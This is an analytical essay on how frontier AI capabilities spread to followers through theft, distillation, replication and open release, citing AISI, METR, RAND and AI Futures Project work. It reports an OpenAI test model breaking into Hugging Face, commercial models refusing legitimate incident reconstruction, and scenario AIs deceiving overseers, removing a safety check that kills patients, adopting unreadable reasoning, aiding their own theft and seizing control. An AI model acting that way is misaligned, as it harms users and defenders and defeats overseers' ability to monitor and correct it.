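The most detailed recent estimate covers only hacking skills. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and predates the release of Kimi K3's weights. That same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, by AISI and its American counterpart, reported that Kimi K3 was significantly below the newest frontier models. Estimates of the gap in general ability, such as Scott Alexander's in August, are also around six months.

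AI 2027 did well on its one forecast about open models. About five months after Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model, came out in November 2025, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched it on AISI's short hacking tasks, though V4-Pro did worse on long simulated attacks. The lag between Agent-0 and the open model in the scenario is roughly the same. The real lag could still widen. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and AISI didn't claim that open models would soon match them.

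### Who has to wait when a lab withholds a model?

People who favour withholding a powerful AI model usually argue that it gains time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks whom it delays. In the paper's model, a lab has just built an AI system useful for both attack and defence, and a hypothetical planner picks the release policy that is best for society. The lab can offer controlled access, give chosen defenders a head start before publishing, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions.

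If a lab withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain public software, can also look for one but often have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers have little chance of getting such a model unless somebody publishes one.

Commey gives the adversaries and the defenders each a rate, λ, at which they obtain a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is

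1 − e^(−λt)

When several independent channels are open, their rates add up. If theft alone would take an average of two years and distillation alone four, their rates are 0.5 and 0.25 per year, which sum to 0.75, or an average wait of sixteen months. Closing one channel lengthens the wait, but followers can still get the capabilities through the other.

Publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, in the simplest version of the model. So if q is how useful the model is to a group, publication adds this much to the group's expected capability at time t:

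q × e^(−λt)

The formula multiplies the model's usefulness to a group by the chance that the group would still lack a substitute. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, 61 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute after a year of withholding. If the model is equally useful to both, publication adds more to the defenders, because more of them would still lack a substitute.

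The main result is that withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. This doesn't mean that the lab should publish. Publication gives opportunistic attackers almost the full value of q, since they had almost no other way to get it, and nobody can recall a published file. A model that is much more useful for attack than for defence can also reverse the comparison. The same formula favours withholding if defenders find substitutes faster.

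Commey compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 44 percent, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and publishing with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey allowed. With wider ranges, controlled access came out best in 32 percent. The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more than how fast adversaries found substitutes. Controlled access came out best in less than 3 percent of cases in the lowest quarter of misuse and 38 percent in the highest.

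All of these numbers are assumptions, and nobody has measured the rates. The model is more useful for showing what a lab would need to find out before claiming that secrecy gains time, including how long each group would take to get something comparable.

### When a rival publishes anyway

Commey considers a state that already has an equivalent model. If a lab withholds its own model, defenders lose any benefit it would have given them, and the state is no less capable. Withholding could still be right if publication would lead to enough new misuse by others.

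A rival's open release is a more extreme case because it reaches states, hospitals and amateurs on the same day, whereas the formulas assume that each group finds its substitute independently. Commey lists this assumption among the model's limitations. Once a rival has published an equivalent model, opportunistic attackers and defenders both have it, so the leader prevents little misuse and deprives defenders of little by keeping its own version closed. The leader can still withhold any capabilities that the rival hasn't matched.

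That reasoning assumes that people can run what they download. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A government or large company could start almost at once, but a small hospital probably couldn't. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, published in 2025, needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. A leader that publishes a small model can therefore help defenders who can't run a rival's large one.

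Defenders sometimes rely on a follower's openly released model. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Hugging Face first asked commercial models to help reconstruct the attack, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the records private. Commey notes that we can't tell from one incident how often commercial models refuse such requests or how much GLM-5.2 contributed.

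A follower that releases its model openly also limits the head start the leader can give defenders. In Commey's baseline, defenders who get early access take an average of just under five months to put protection in place. If attackers could get the capability only from a rival's open release, each defender would have an 88 percent chance of being ready in time with a ten-month lag and a 57 percent chance with a four-month lag. Ten and four months are the longest and shortest lags in AISI's estimates for 2025 and 2026. The leader can't lengthen the lag by keeping its own model closed for longer. American chip controls might slow the training of the next Chinese model, but they can't stop a Chinese lab from releasing one it has already trained.

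## Can followers catch up by their own work?

A follower that can't steal, download or distil a model has to train its own. It usually needs less time and money than the leader did, because much of the leader's spending goes on ideas that fail. Once the leader has a working system, other developers know the problem can be solved, and often roughly how. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from customers. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, with a paper describing its training that later developers could start from.

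Costs also fall without any particular breakthrough. Newer chips do more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms get the same result from fewer calculations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability each year, from a performance effect, in which each developer gets a better model for the same money.

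If the cost of training a model to a given level of ability halves in a year, a follower with $100 million can now train the model that cost the leader $200 million a year ago. But if the leader spends $200 million again, it gets a model that would have cost $400 million last year, so the follower is still behind. If the leader also keeps its better algorithms secret, the follower's costs fall only through cheaper chips and its own ideas.

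Recent delays have been about as long as the one between o1 and R1. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders when it was released in April 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but it fits AISI's finding of a gap of about five months on short hacking tasks and the six months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and an OpenAI model with a similar score. None of these figures isolates replication, because American agencies accuse DeepSeek and Kimi's developer of distilling American models. A lab with the same chips and no access to those models would probably have taken longer.

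### Close rivals in the United States

In *AI 2027*, the other companies are 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. In July 2027, some American ones nearly match the coder OpenBrain had in January, without stealing any weights. The AI Futures Project doesn't explain how. OpenBrain's employees still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies that spring, so leaked methods may have helped.

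Reaching OpenBrain's January level doesn't make the trailing companies competitive. In the six months since, OpenBrain's AI systems have helped it do algorithmic research that would ordinarily take more than two years. The trailing companies ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has the President's support. OpenBrain then releases Agent-3-mini, which is far better than anything they sell.

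The AI Futures Project also published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which the American race is much closer. In early 2027, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs are both only a month behind OpenBrain. When OpenBrain's model starts reasoning in a dense code that is efficient but unreadable to people, NeuroMorph quickly does the same with its own. China's DeepCent is still more than six months behind and steals Agent-2, as in the original story.

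With rivals a month behind, no company wants to slow down. Some executives want their engineers to have more time to fix the models, but others argue that being first brings the revenue and investment needed for more chips. The companies release their new agents. A hospital network uses one, Neuro-2, to update the software for its medication dispensers. Neuro-2 removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die of overdoses.

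The close race also gives the government options it lacks in *AI 2027*. When there is evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving OpenBrain, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the President can shut down Agent-4 and let Elara-3 keep working under strict controls. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain loses its lead when Agent-4 is shut down. In the variant, the President makes OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris, the reverse of the forced sale in *AI 2027*.

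The one-month gap widens. Elaris has more compute than its rivals but at first refuses to use the unreadable reasoning because it makes bad behaviour harder to catch. By July OpenBrain is pulling away from both competitors, and they consider a merger. Elaris adopts the method only after NeuroMorph's research helps it avoid the same misbehaviour. A follower in this story can therefore know what the leader did, have the chips to copy it and still fall behind because it is more careful.

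China doesn't replicate the leading models, and theft matters even more than in *AI 2027*. Chinese spies are inside all three American companies. In October they steal Agent-4 with its own help, because it wants allies and computers outside OpenBrain's control. By November China is ahead of the United States. Fast replication among the American companies makes their race closer, but it doesn't reduce China's reliance on stolen weights, and it gives Chinese spies more companies to steal from.

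The variant is weak evidence about the effect of close competition alone, because it also changes how Agent-4 reacts to being shut down, makes alignment slightly easier, and makes the American government somewhat more competent. The early rush to release products follows most clearly from the close race, since it happens before Agent-4 exists.

### When a lead feeds itself

In *AI 2027*, followers fall behind because the leader's AI does more and more of the research. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), examines when an early lead in AGI would grow by itself until the follower couldn't recover. It models two blocs of countries and tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI adoption, hardware and income.

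After the leader's initial head start ends, and while hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the race. In slightly simplified notation, T is the technology gap and D is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI each economy uses.

yearly change in T = a × T + β × D

yearly change in D = ρ × T + c × D

The parameter a measures how the technology gap changes on its own. It is negative if followers imitate the leader and the gap shrinks, and positive if the leader's AI improves itself faster than followers can catch up. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, and ρ measures how much its AI use rises as its technology improves. In Sytsma's simulations, c is always negative because followers gradually adopt AI too.

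Both gaps close only if a + c is below zero and a × c is greater than β × ρ. If each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own, a and c are both −0.2 and their product is 0.04. The follower then catches up if β and ρ are both 0.1, because their product is 0.01. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and even a small lead keeps growing. The two conditions can't both hold when a is positive, so the leader's dominance lasts if its AI improves itself quickly enough to make a positive.

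Hardware can also widen a lead. When chips are scarce, each bloc can use only as much AI as its hardware allows. The leader earns more, spends some of the extra income on chips and data centres, uses more AI and learns more from using it. A chip shortage may therefore slow the leader at first but later protect its lead, because the poorer follower can't afford to expand as fast.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The blocs converged in about a fifth of them. The leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income in 2,024 simulations. Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of those, the hardware loop drove 80, and learning from deployment drove only 2. The simulations with self-improving technology took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap.

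These proportions depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew *a* evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations had self-improving technology from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those reached a 100-fold income gap, against about 5 percent of the rest. So the result is little guide to how likely lasting dominance is. It shows that dominance depends mostly on whether *a* is positive once AI does the research, which nobody has measured.

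The upper limit of 0.50 depends on an assumption about how much followers can replicate. Sytsma starts from software efficiency that doubles every six months, supposes that automated research makes this improvement four times as fast, and counts half of the gain towards the technology gap. The report then assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have imitated what they can. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would fall to about 0.2, which would still be enough for a growing lead.

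The model also leaves out things that could help a follower. It has no alliances, and its parameters stay constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, a runaway lead would level off at a very large size. The model assumes that AGI can replace any worker and works reliably. It predicts a gap in income, which differs from the lead in most AGI scenarios. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income might still build a dangerous AI system a few years after the leader.

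Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income reached five times its own. The stronger of two policies restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and to the supplies it needed for more hardware. At full strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-improving technology but only 12 percent of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12 percent to about 25 percent. A follower that waits to see whether replication works may therefore be too late for other policies to work.

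There is some evidence that revenue pays for further growth. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Companies with more revenue can buy more compute. But at least within the United States, the company that started with more revenue didn't grow faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year, while Anthropic's grew about tenfold from a smaller base.

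### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

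METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's combined test index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation.

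In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that a doubling of overall progress requires a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Training compute kept growing at its old rate, so for overall progress to double, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

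Cotra then allows for new ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out, which raises the figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra doubts that the company could have got the same result by hiring more people, however many. If that is right, a follower without comparable AI couldn't make up for the lack with a larger staff.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which applies if progress is twice as fast as before and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company has crossed it. In early November Anthropic wrote in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and not on what current ones have done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from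 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying the aim was to keep back information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR couldn't publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or its details of bottlenecks. The redactions are only weak evidence that Anthropic has methods or results its competitors lack, because a company would rather keep such data private even if its competitors already had something similar.

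The assessment compares Anthropic with its own past and doesn't measure its lead over other developers. When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. At face value, Anthropic was gaining on the others. But METR says the difference could also arise without such a gain, if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or if it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

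Even if AI is speeding up research, followers can still replicate the leader's work unless the leader keeps that advantage to itself. Public models show less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their own models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. A rival lab can buy far more use of a model than an ordinary customer can, but only after the leader puts the model on sale.

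### How much do chips limit a follower?

Better AI helps a lab less if the lab can't test the AI's ideas. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. By June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run AI programmers and 25 percent for experiments. In September, OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 get through a year of thinking every week, but a shortage of compute for experiments still limits the speed-up in algorithmic progress to about 50 times.

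Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to combine the two:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. Counting that growth in research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half. METR could still be right that training compute didn't cause the speed-up, because training compute is separate from research compute.

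The formula also gives a rough estimate of a follower's pace. A follower with equally good researchers but a ninth of the leader's research compute, the ratio Parrack estimates for all Chinese and American compute, would progress at about 37 percent of the leader's pace. Once AI does most of the research, chips provide the labour as well as the experiments. With a ninth of the chips, the follower then has a ninth of both, and its pace drops to 11 percent.

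A follower can still avoid falling further behind if copying an advance is cheap enough. Replication would have to cost about 2.7 times less than discovery in the first case and nine times less in the second. Nobody knows how much cheaper replication is, and the difference probably varies between advances. A simple change to a training method might cost almost nothing to repeat, while a very large training run has to be paid for again. If the leader stopped releasing models, a follower could also lose some of this cost advantage, because it would no longer know which results were possible.

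The compute ratio between two companies can be much smaller than the ratio between their countries. In *AI 2027*, American companies have seven times China's compute, but OpenBrain has only twice DeepCent's. DeepCent progresses half as fast as OpenBrain, which is what the formula predicts if AI does all the research. If the US government merged the American companies, replication would be much harder for China.

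Diminishing returns could help followers catch up. In an example from the AI Futures Project, human researchers would need five to ten years to reach the limits of what better algorithms can do. With AI making progress 100 times as fast, the leader would reach those limits in 18 to 37 days and then slow down sharply, while followers could keep advancing toward them. Even before the leader reaches them, each new improvement takes it more work than the last, while followers are still working on easier ones.

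*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is a reason to expect the leaders to keep speeding up in 2027, but Anthropic's redactions make its strength hard to judge. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and warns that the link with wider abilities is uncertain. Its researchers found that AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though employees saw early signs that it might soon.

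If the leader's advantage had already begun to compound, Chinese models should have fallen further behind during 2026. Public tests don't show this: AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking skills fell, and estimates of the general lag stayed near six months. A follower that stays six months behind a leader moving twice as fast as before must have sped up too, whether through its own AI, distillation or better engineering. But these tests cover only models that outsiders can use, and any widening of the gap would appear first in the models that American companies keep for their own research.

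## How do scenarios without a single lasting leader treat diffusion?

Most of the scenarios discussed so far treat a follower's progress as a problem for the leader, but in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* it is partly the goal. The United States and China agree on a common ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together, and companies publish the kind of methods that OpenBrain guarded in *AI 2027*. Three other texts also describe worlds in which several parties have advanced AI, but they differ on which kinds of spread anyone can stop.

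### What Plan A publishes and what it locks up

Under the deal, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks controlling the supply would be easy because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. He says the monitoring technology for the data centres would take one or two years to get ready.

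A supplement, *AI 2040 transparency plan*, describes two kinds of data centre. Inference centres run approved models for customers, who can send any request, but only the models' verified answers can leave the centre. Research centres hold everything needed to train new models. They keep the weights and some of the training data in a closed database that no person can look into. The code, the prompts and the models' written reasoning go into a second database, from which anyone in the world can request material. Outsiders can also buy compute in the research centres and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as a company's own researchers.

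Only about 1 megabyte of data a second can leave. An auction decides who uses that capacity, and a copy of everything that leaves goes into a free public database. The limit slows the theft of weights but barely slows the spread of methods, because methods are much smaller. The 10 kilobytes of top secrets in Dean's security test would get out in a hundredth of a second. A 10-terabyte file, the size of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*, would take almost four months even if nothing else used the connection. A thief would also have to hide the weights in data that anyone can examine. If stolen weights made up 1 percent of the traffic, the same file would take about 32 years, which fits Alexander's remark that getting a model out over the network would take decades.

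The AI Futures Project wants weights to be safe from the strongest states because a leak would greatly speed up secret projects and make misuse easier, though it doesn't think either would necessarily be fatal. The weights of frontier models stay inside the data centres, so nobody can release them openly, but the public can still pay to use the models. That access removes one motive for theft. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that Anthropic's Mythos was not available for outsiders to test, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do.

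### Why help rivals catch up?

The AI Futures Project recommends publishing methods mainly because it expects this to lead to better decisions. Under the deal, officials must decide which new algorithms are too dangerous to allow. If only the companies understood the algorithms, officials would depend on experts from the firms being regulated. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a supportive essay from Planned Obsolescence, expresses the hope that people could learn which research is dangerous and stop doing it.

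Publishing also reduces what a company gains from taking risks. A company might research AI that reasons in a form people can't read, for fear that a competitor will develop it first. If every method immediately became public, the company would lose the ability to monitor its model and gain no lasting advantage.

Followers get the core algorithms, and a slower pace gives them time to catch up. The AI Futures Project counts this as a benefit because a small group will find it harder to seize control if many companies in many countries have similarly powerful AI. People whose own government uses AI for propaganda may also be able to use a foreign model instead.

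The drawback of publishing is that secret projects get the methods too. The group roughly estimates that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, rather than all of it, because part of the progress lies in large datasets, which are harder to pass on. If researchers worked inside a guarded boundary and only redacted reports came out, about 47 percent would still leak, because staff would go home and tell their governments what they had learned. To reduce the leak to 14 percent, researchers and auditors would have to live on site and send nothing out.

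The group admits that its members aren't security experts. But if the estimates are about right, guarding the buildings would remove most public scrutiny, and nearly half of the methods would still leak. Plan A is therefore meant to slow the discovery of new methods, with most improvement coming from larger training runs, which inspectors can count.

The AI Futures Project considers all three arrangements compatible with the treaty. The deal in Plan A could survive without the publication of methods, though with worse oversight, so publication is not the decisive channel. The deal is more threatened by a secret project obtaining model weights, or by a developer replicating frontier AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

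### Theft after the treaty

Dean and Greenblatt, who both wrote about the theft in *AI 2027*, are among Plan A's six authors, as listed in *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. Their new scenario makes a stolen model less useful without making China more trustworthy. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent could run the stolen Agent-2 on a large share of China's chips. In Plan A, a thief could use a stolen model freely only on the 1.5 percent of chips that might escape inspection, and would have little reason to steal methods that are already public.

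Such a project is estimated to need more than a decade, although superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal. Greenblatt's formula for research progress, which Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, helps to explain the difference. If the hidden project had 1.5 percent of the compute that the leading company would have used, and equally good researchers, it would move at about 15 percent of the company's pace and need six or seven years for one year's progress. If AI did all the research, labour would shrink along with compute, and the same progress would take about 67 years.

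Published methods would shorten both times, as would stolen weights if the stolen model were better than anything the project could train itself. The group writes in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain.

### Objections to Plan A

One commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion argued that if researchers share ideas freely, they will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, punish anyone who shared it, and station Chinese officials in American labs and American officials in Chinese ones. An author of the plan replied that limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The author was open to such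 limits if there were political will for them and someone could reduce that harm.

Another participant asked what would happen if both governments knew a very efficient algorithm and nobody else did. Neither could tell whether the other was secretly running it. The commenter accepted that this would be very bad and valued secrecy mainly for the delay it would bring.

Plan A faces a version of this problem. Alexander warns that a deal that depends on counting chips can't work once someone can train a dangerous model on academic-grade hardware. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, a capability that took 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 would take about 3×10²³ in 2040, roughly a sixtieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Regulators would have to stop that trend, but Alexander expects them only to slow it. This is one reason he wants the deal to achieve its purpose within a few decades.

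Existing open models are another weak point. A commenter doubted that these models would stay harmless as new techniques appeared, and thought that companies would still profit from being first with a discovery. Someone replied that Dean had half conceded the second point on a podcast, saying that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" has to come from regulation. The danger from open models depends on how many published advances a small group could cheaply add to a model it had already downloaded.

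A third critic doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In the critic's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset, and its model becomes subtly smarter. By the time the American regulator has discussed it with its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the technique. The critic would rather destroy many of the chips and chip factories, arguing that governments are better at controlling physical objects.

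An author answered that this might be as good as Plan A, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. The critic replied that a secret project in such a world would have no robot industry or giant data centres to take over, and that spies would probably discover it.

Others doubt that the plan is politically feasible. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes open research but objects that the plan has no procedures for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that an American president could quickly compel AI companies, reorganise their computers and bind the country for a decade. The AI Futures Project itself expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose full publication, because it would help their competitors. By the plan's own reasoning, publishing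 the methods would be a mistake if the political side of the plan failed, because followers could use them on as many chips as they had, with nobody inspecting.

### Deterring states and denying everyone else

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and in the extreme with strikes on its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and it doesn't depend on a treaty. For it to work, a follower has to see what the leader is doing and be able to damage the project, but doesn't have to match the leader's model.

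Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to stop AI capabilities from spreading to terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips through shipping records and inventories, and the chips could report their location. Companies would guard the weights of the most advanced models and build in safeguards against dangerous use, much as firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers. They think this is feasible because governments have restricted fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of game-theory models for RAND, Root (2026) supports part of the argument, suggesting that shared risks such as misuse and proliferation could give rivals reason to cooperate.

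Deterrence still works fairly well if the main channel of diffusion changes. A China that kept pace by distillation could threaten American data centres as easily as one that kept pace by theft. The threat weakens only if replication takes so little compute that a project no longer needs a large data centre that rivals could attack.

Denying AI to rogue actors is much more fragile, because model weights are files that anyone can copy, while a thief has to physically remove fissile material. Guarding American weights does little if a follower publishes a comparable model. Tracking chips would still hinder a small group that wanted to run a very large model, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running a small one on a laptop.

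*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls it unrealistic to restrain the leader by threatening sabotage, warns that a race gives states more reason to strike first, and recommends making AI systems harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, so that states have less reason to join an all-out race. Better-protected data centres would make a surprise attack less tempting, but they would also weaken the threat of sabotage. Plan A keeps a version of that threat by putting new data centres where the other side can reach them, and adds inspectors so that neither government has to guess what its rival is doing.

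### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents scenarios that differ in how many actors develop AGI and who gains power as a result. The Centre for Future Generations also varies the number of actors in its scenarios. Pavel, Ke and colleagues interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability.

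| Scenario | Who develops AGI | What helps or hinders followers |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Labs in the US, Europe, China and Japan | Several labs succeed independently; the US and its allies restrict chips and data |
| Cold War 2 | The US and China | Each succeeds although the other tries to deny it resources; high costs keep most others out |
| The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | Open release, stolen weights or cheap development; chip controls fail |
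| The Corked Bottle | The US and China, slowly and partly in secret | A treaty restricts development, but both sides skirt it |
| The New '90s | The US | Chip controls, strong security or a lack of alternative methods keep China over a year behind |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains most | China leads in putting AI to use across its economy and society |
| The AGI Coup | A few rich companies | High costs limit competition, and the AI systems themselves take control |
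| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The US is ahead | China fears that chip controls will leave it behind for good and may use force |

In the Wild Frontier scenario, Pavel and colleagues treat open release, theft and cheap replication as interchangeable because any of them could spread AGI widely. The policies that could prevent the scenario, however, depend on the route. Guarding weights would help if theft were the cause, but would achieve nothing if dozens of groups could train their own models.

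Pavel and colleagues also name cheap and easy development as a key assumption, which is stronger than the scenario needs. A model that cost billions to train could spread through a single theft or release if the recipients could afford to run it.

The New '90s is similarly loose about why a follower lags. Pavel and colleagues suggest several reasons why China might trail by over a year and don't choose among them. The American lead lasts only if all the channels through which capabilities spread stay mostly closed. Even if the United States enforced chip controls perfectly, it could still lose much of its lead to a stolen model, depending on how much compute the thief already had.

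Chip controls help the United States dominate in the New '90s scenario, but they help push China towards war in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. They note that wide proliferation would probably avert that war, though it would bring other threats. They are also unsure that being first matters much, since a fast follower with enough compute might get most of the benefits.

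They make no specific recommendations for each future, but they say export controls, research funding and international agreements could influence how many actors develop AGI. The Corked Bottle is the closest to Plan A. In that scenario, governments sign a treaty after an AI accident and let foreign monitors into their data centres, but patchy verification leaves each side suspecting the other, and both continue to fund powerful AI. The AI Futures Project also expects cheating and proposes joint control of the chip supply to deal with it.

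### Resilience instead of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a race to superintelligence should guide policy. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people worked, and use "diffusion" mostly for this slow adoption by firms and public services. They think the ability to build capable models spreads more easily, because many organisations already publish their methods and costs keep falling. Followers can therefore gain capabilities through independent replication and open release, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments can prevent this without extraordinary international coordination.

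They also think that trying to limit powerful models to a few companies would do harm. Everyone would depend on those companies' security, and a single leak could undo the whole policy. Outsiders would also have fewer chances to study AI and build defences with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning measures that limit the damage when dangerous capabilities spread. Email providers can filter out fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. Governments can require companies to report incidents and can protect whistleblowers.

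Some evidence supports the view that knowledge is already widespread. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the participants at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. But the leading labs may no longer publish their most valuable methods, and a country short of chips may be unable for years to repeat a very large training run.

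If capabilities spread mainly through theft or distillation, resilience would still be useful, but the claim that nobody can stop the spread would be weaker, since a company can guard its weights better or keep its best model off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest once a capable open model exists, because security at the leading labs cannot undo its release.

Slow adoption also hurts defenders. If institutions take years to adopt new technology, many won't be ready when a rival publishes a dangerous model, so work on resilience has to begin well before then.

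The largest disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Séb Krier, another critic of Plan A, argued that the plan fixed too much in advance and left little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project denied this in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, and one of its members wrote in the comments that nearly everything else depends on whether AI far smarter than people is possible. Alexander accepts much the same about his own case, writing that he is wrong about everything if AI will bring only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s.

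A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked about the downside of Plan A if progress is slower than the plan assumes, since the best preparations for a normal technology are different. Inspecting every large data centre and capping what companies may build would then be an expensive mistake. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against slow progress in the models, but weak evidence of how quickly a hospital will change its software.

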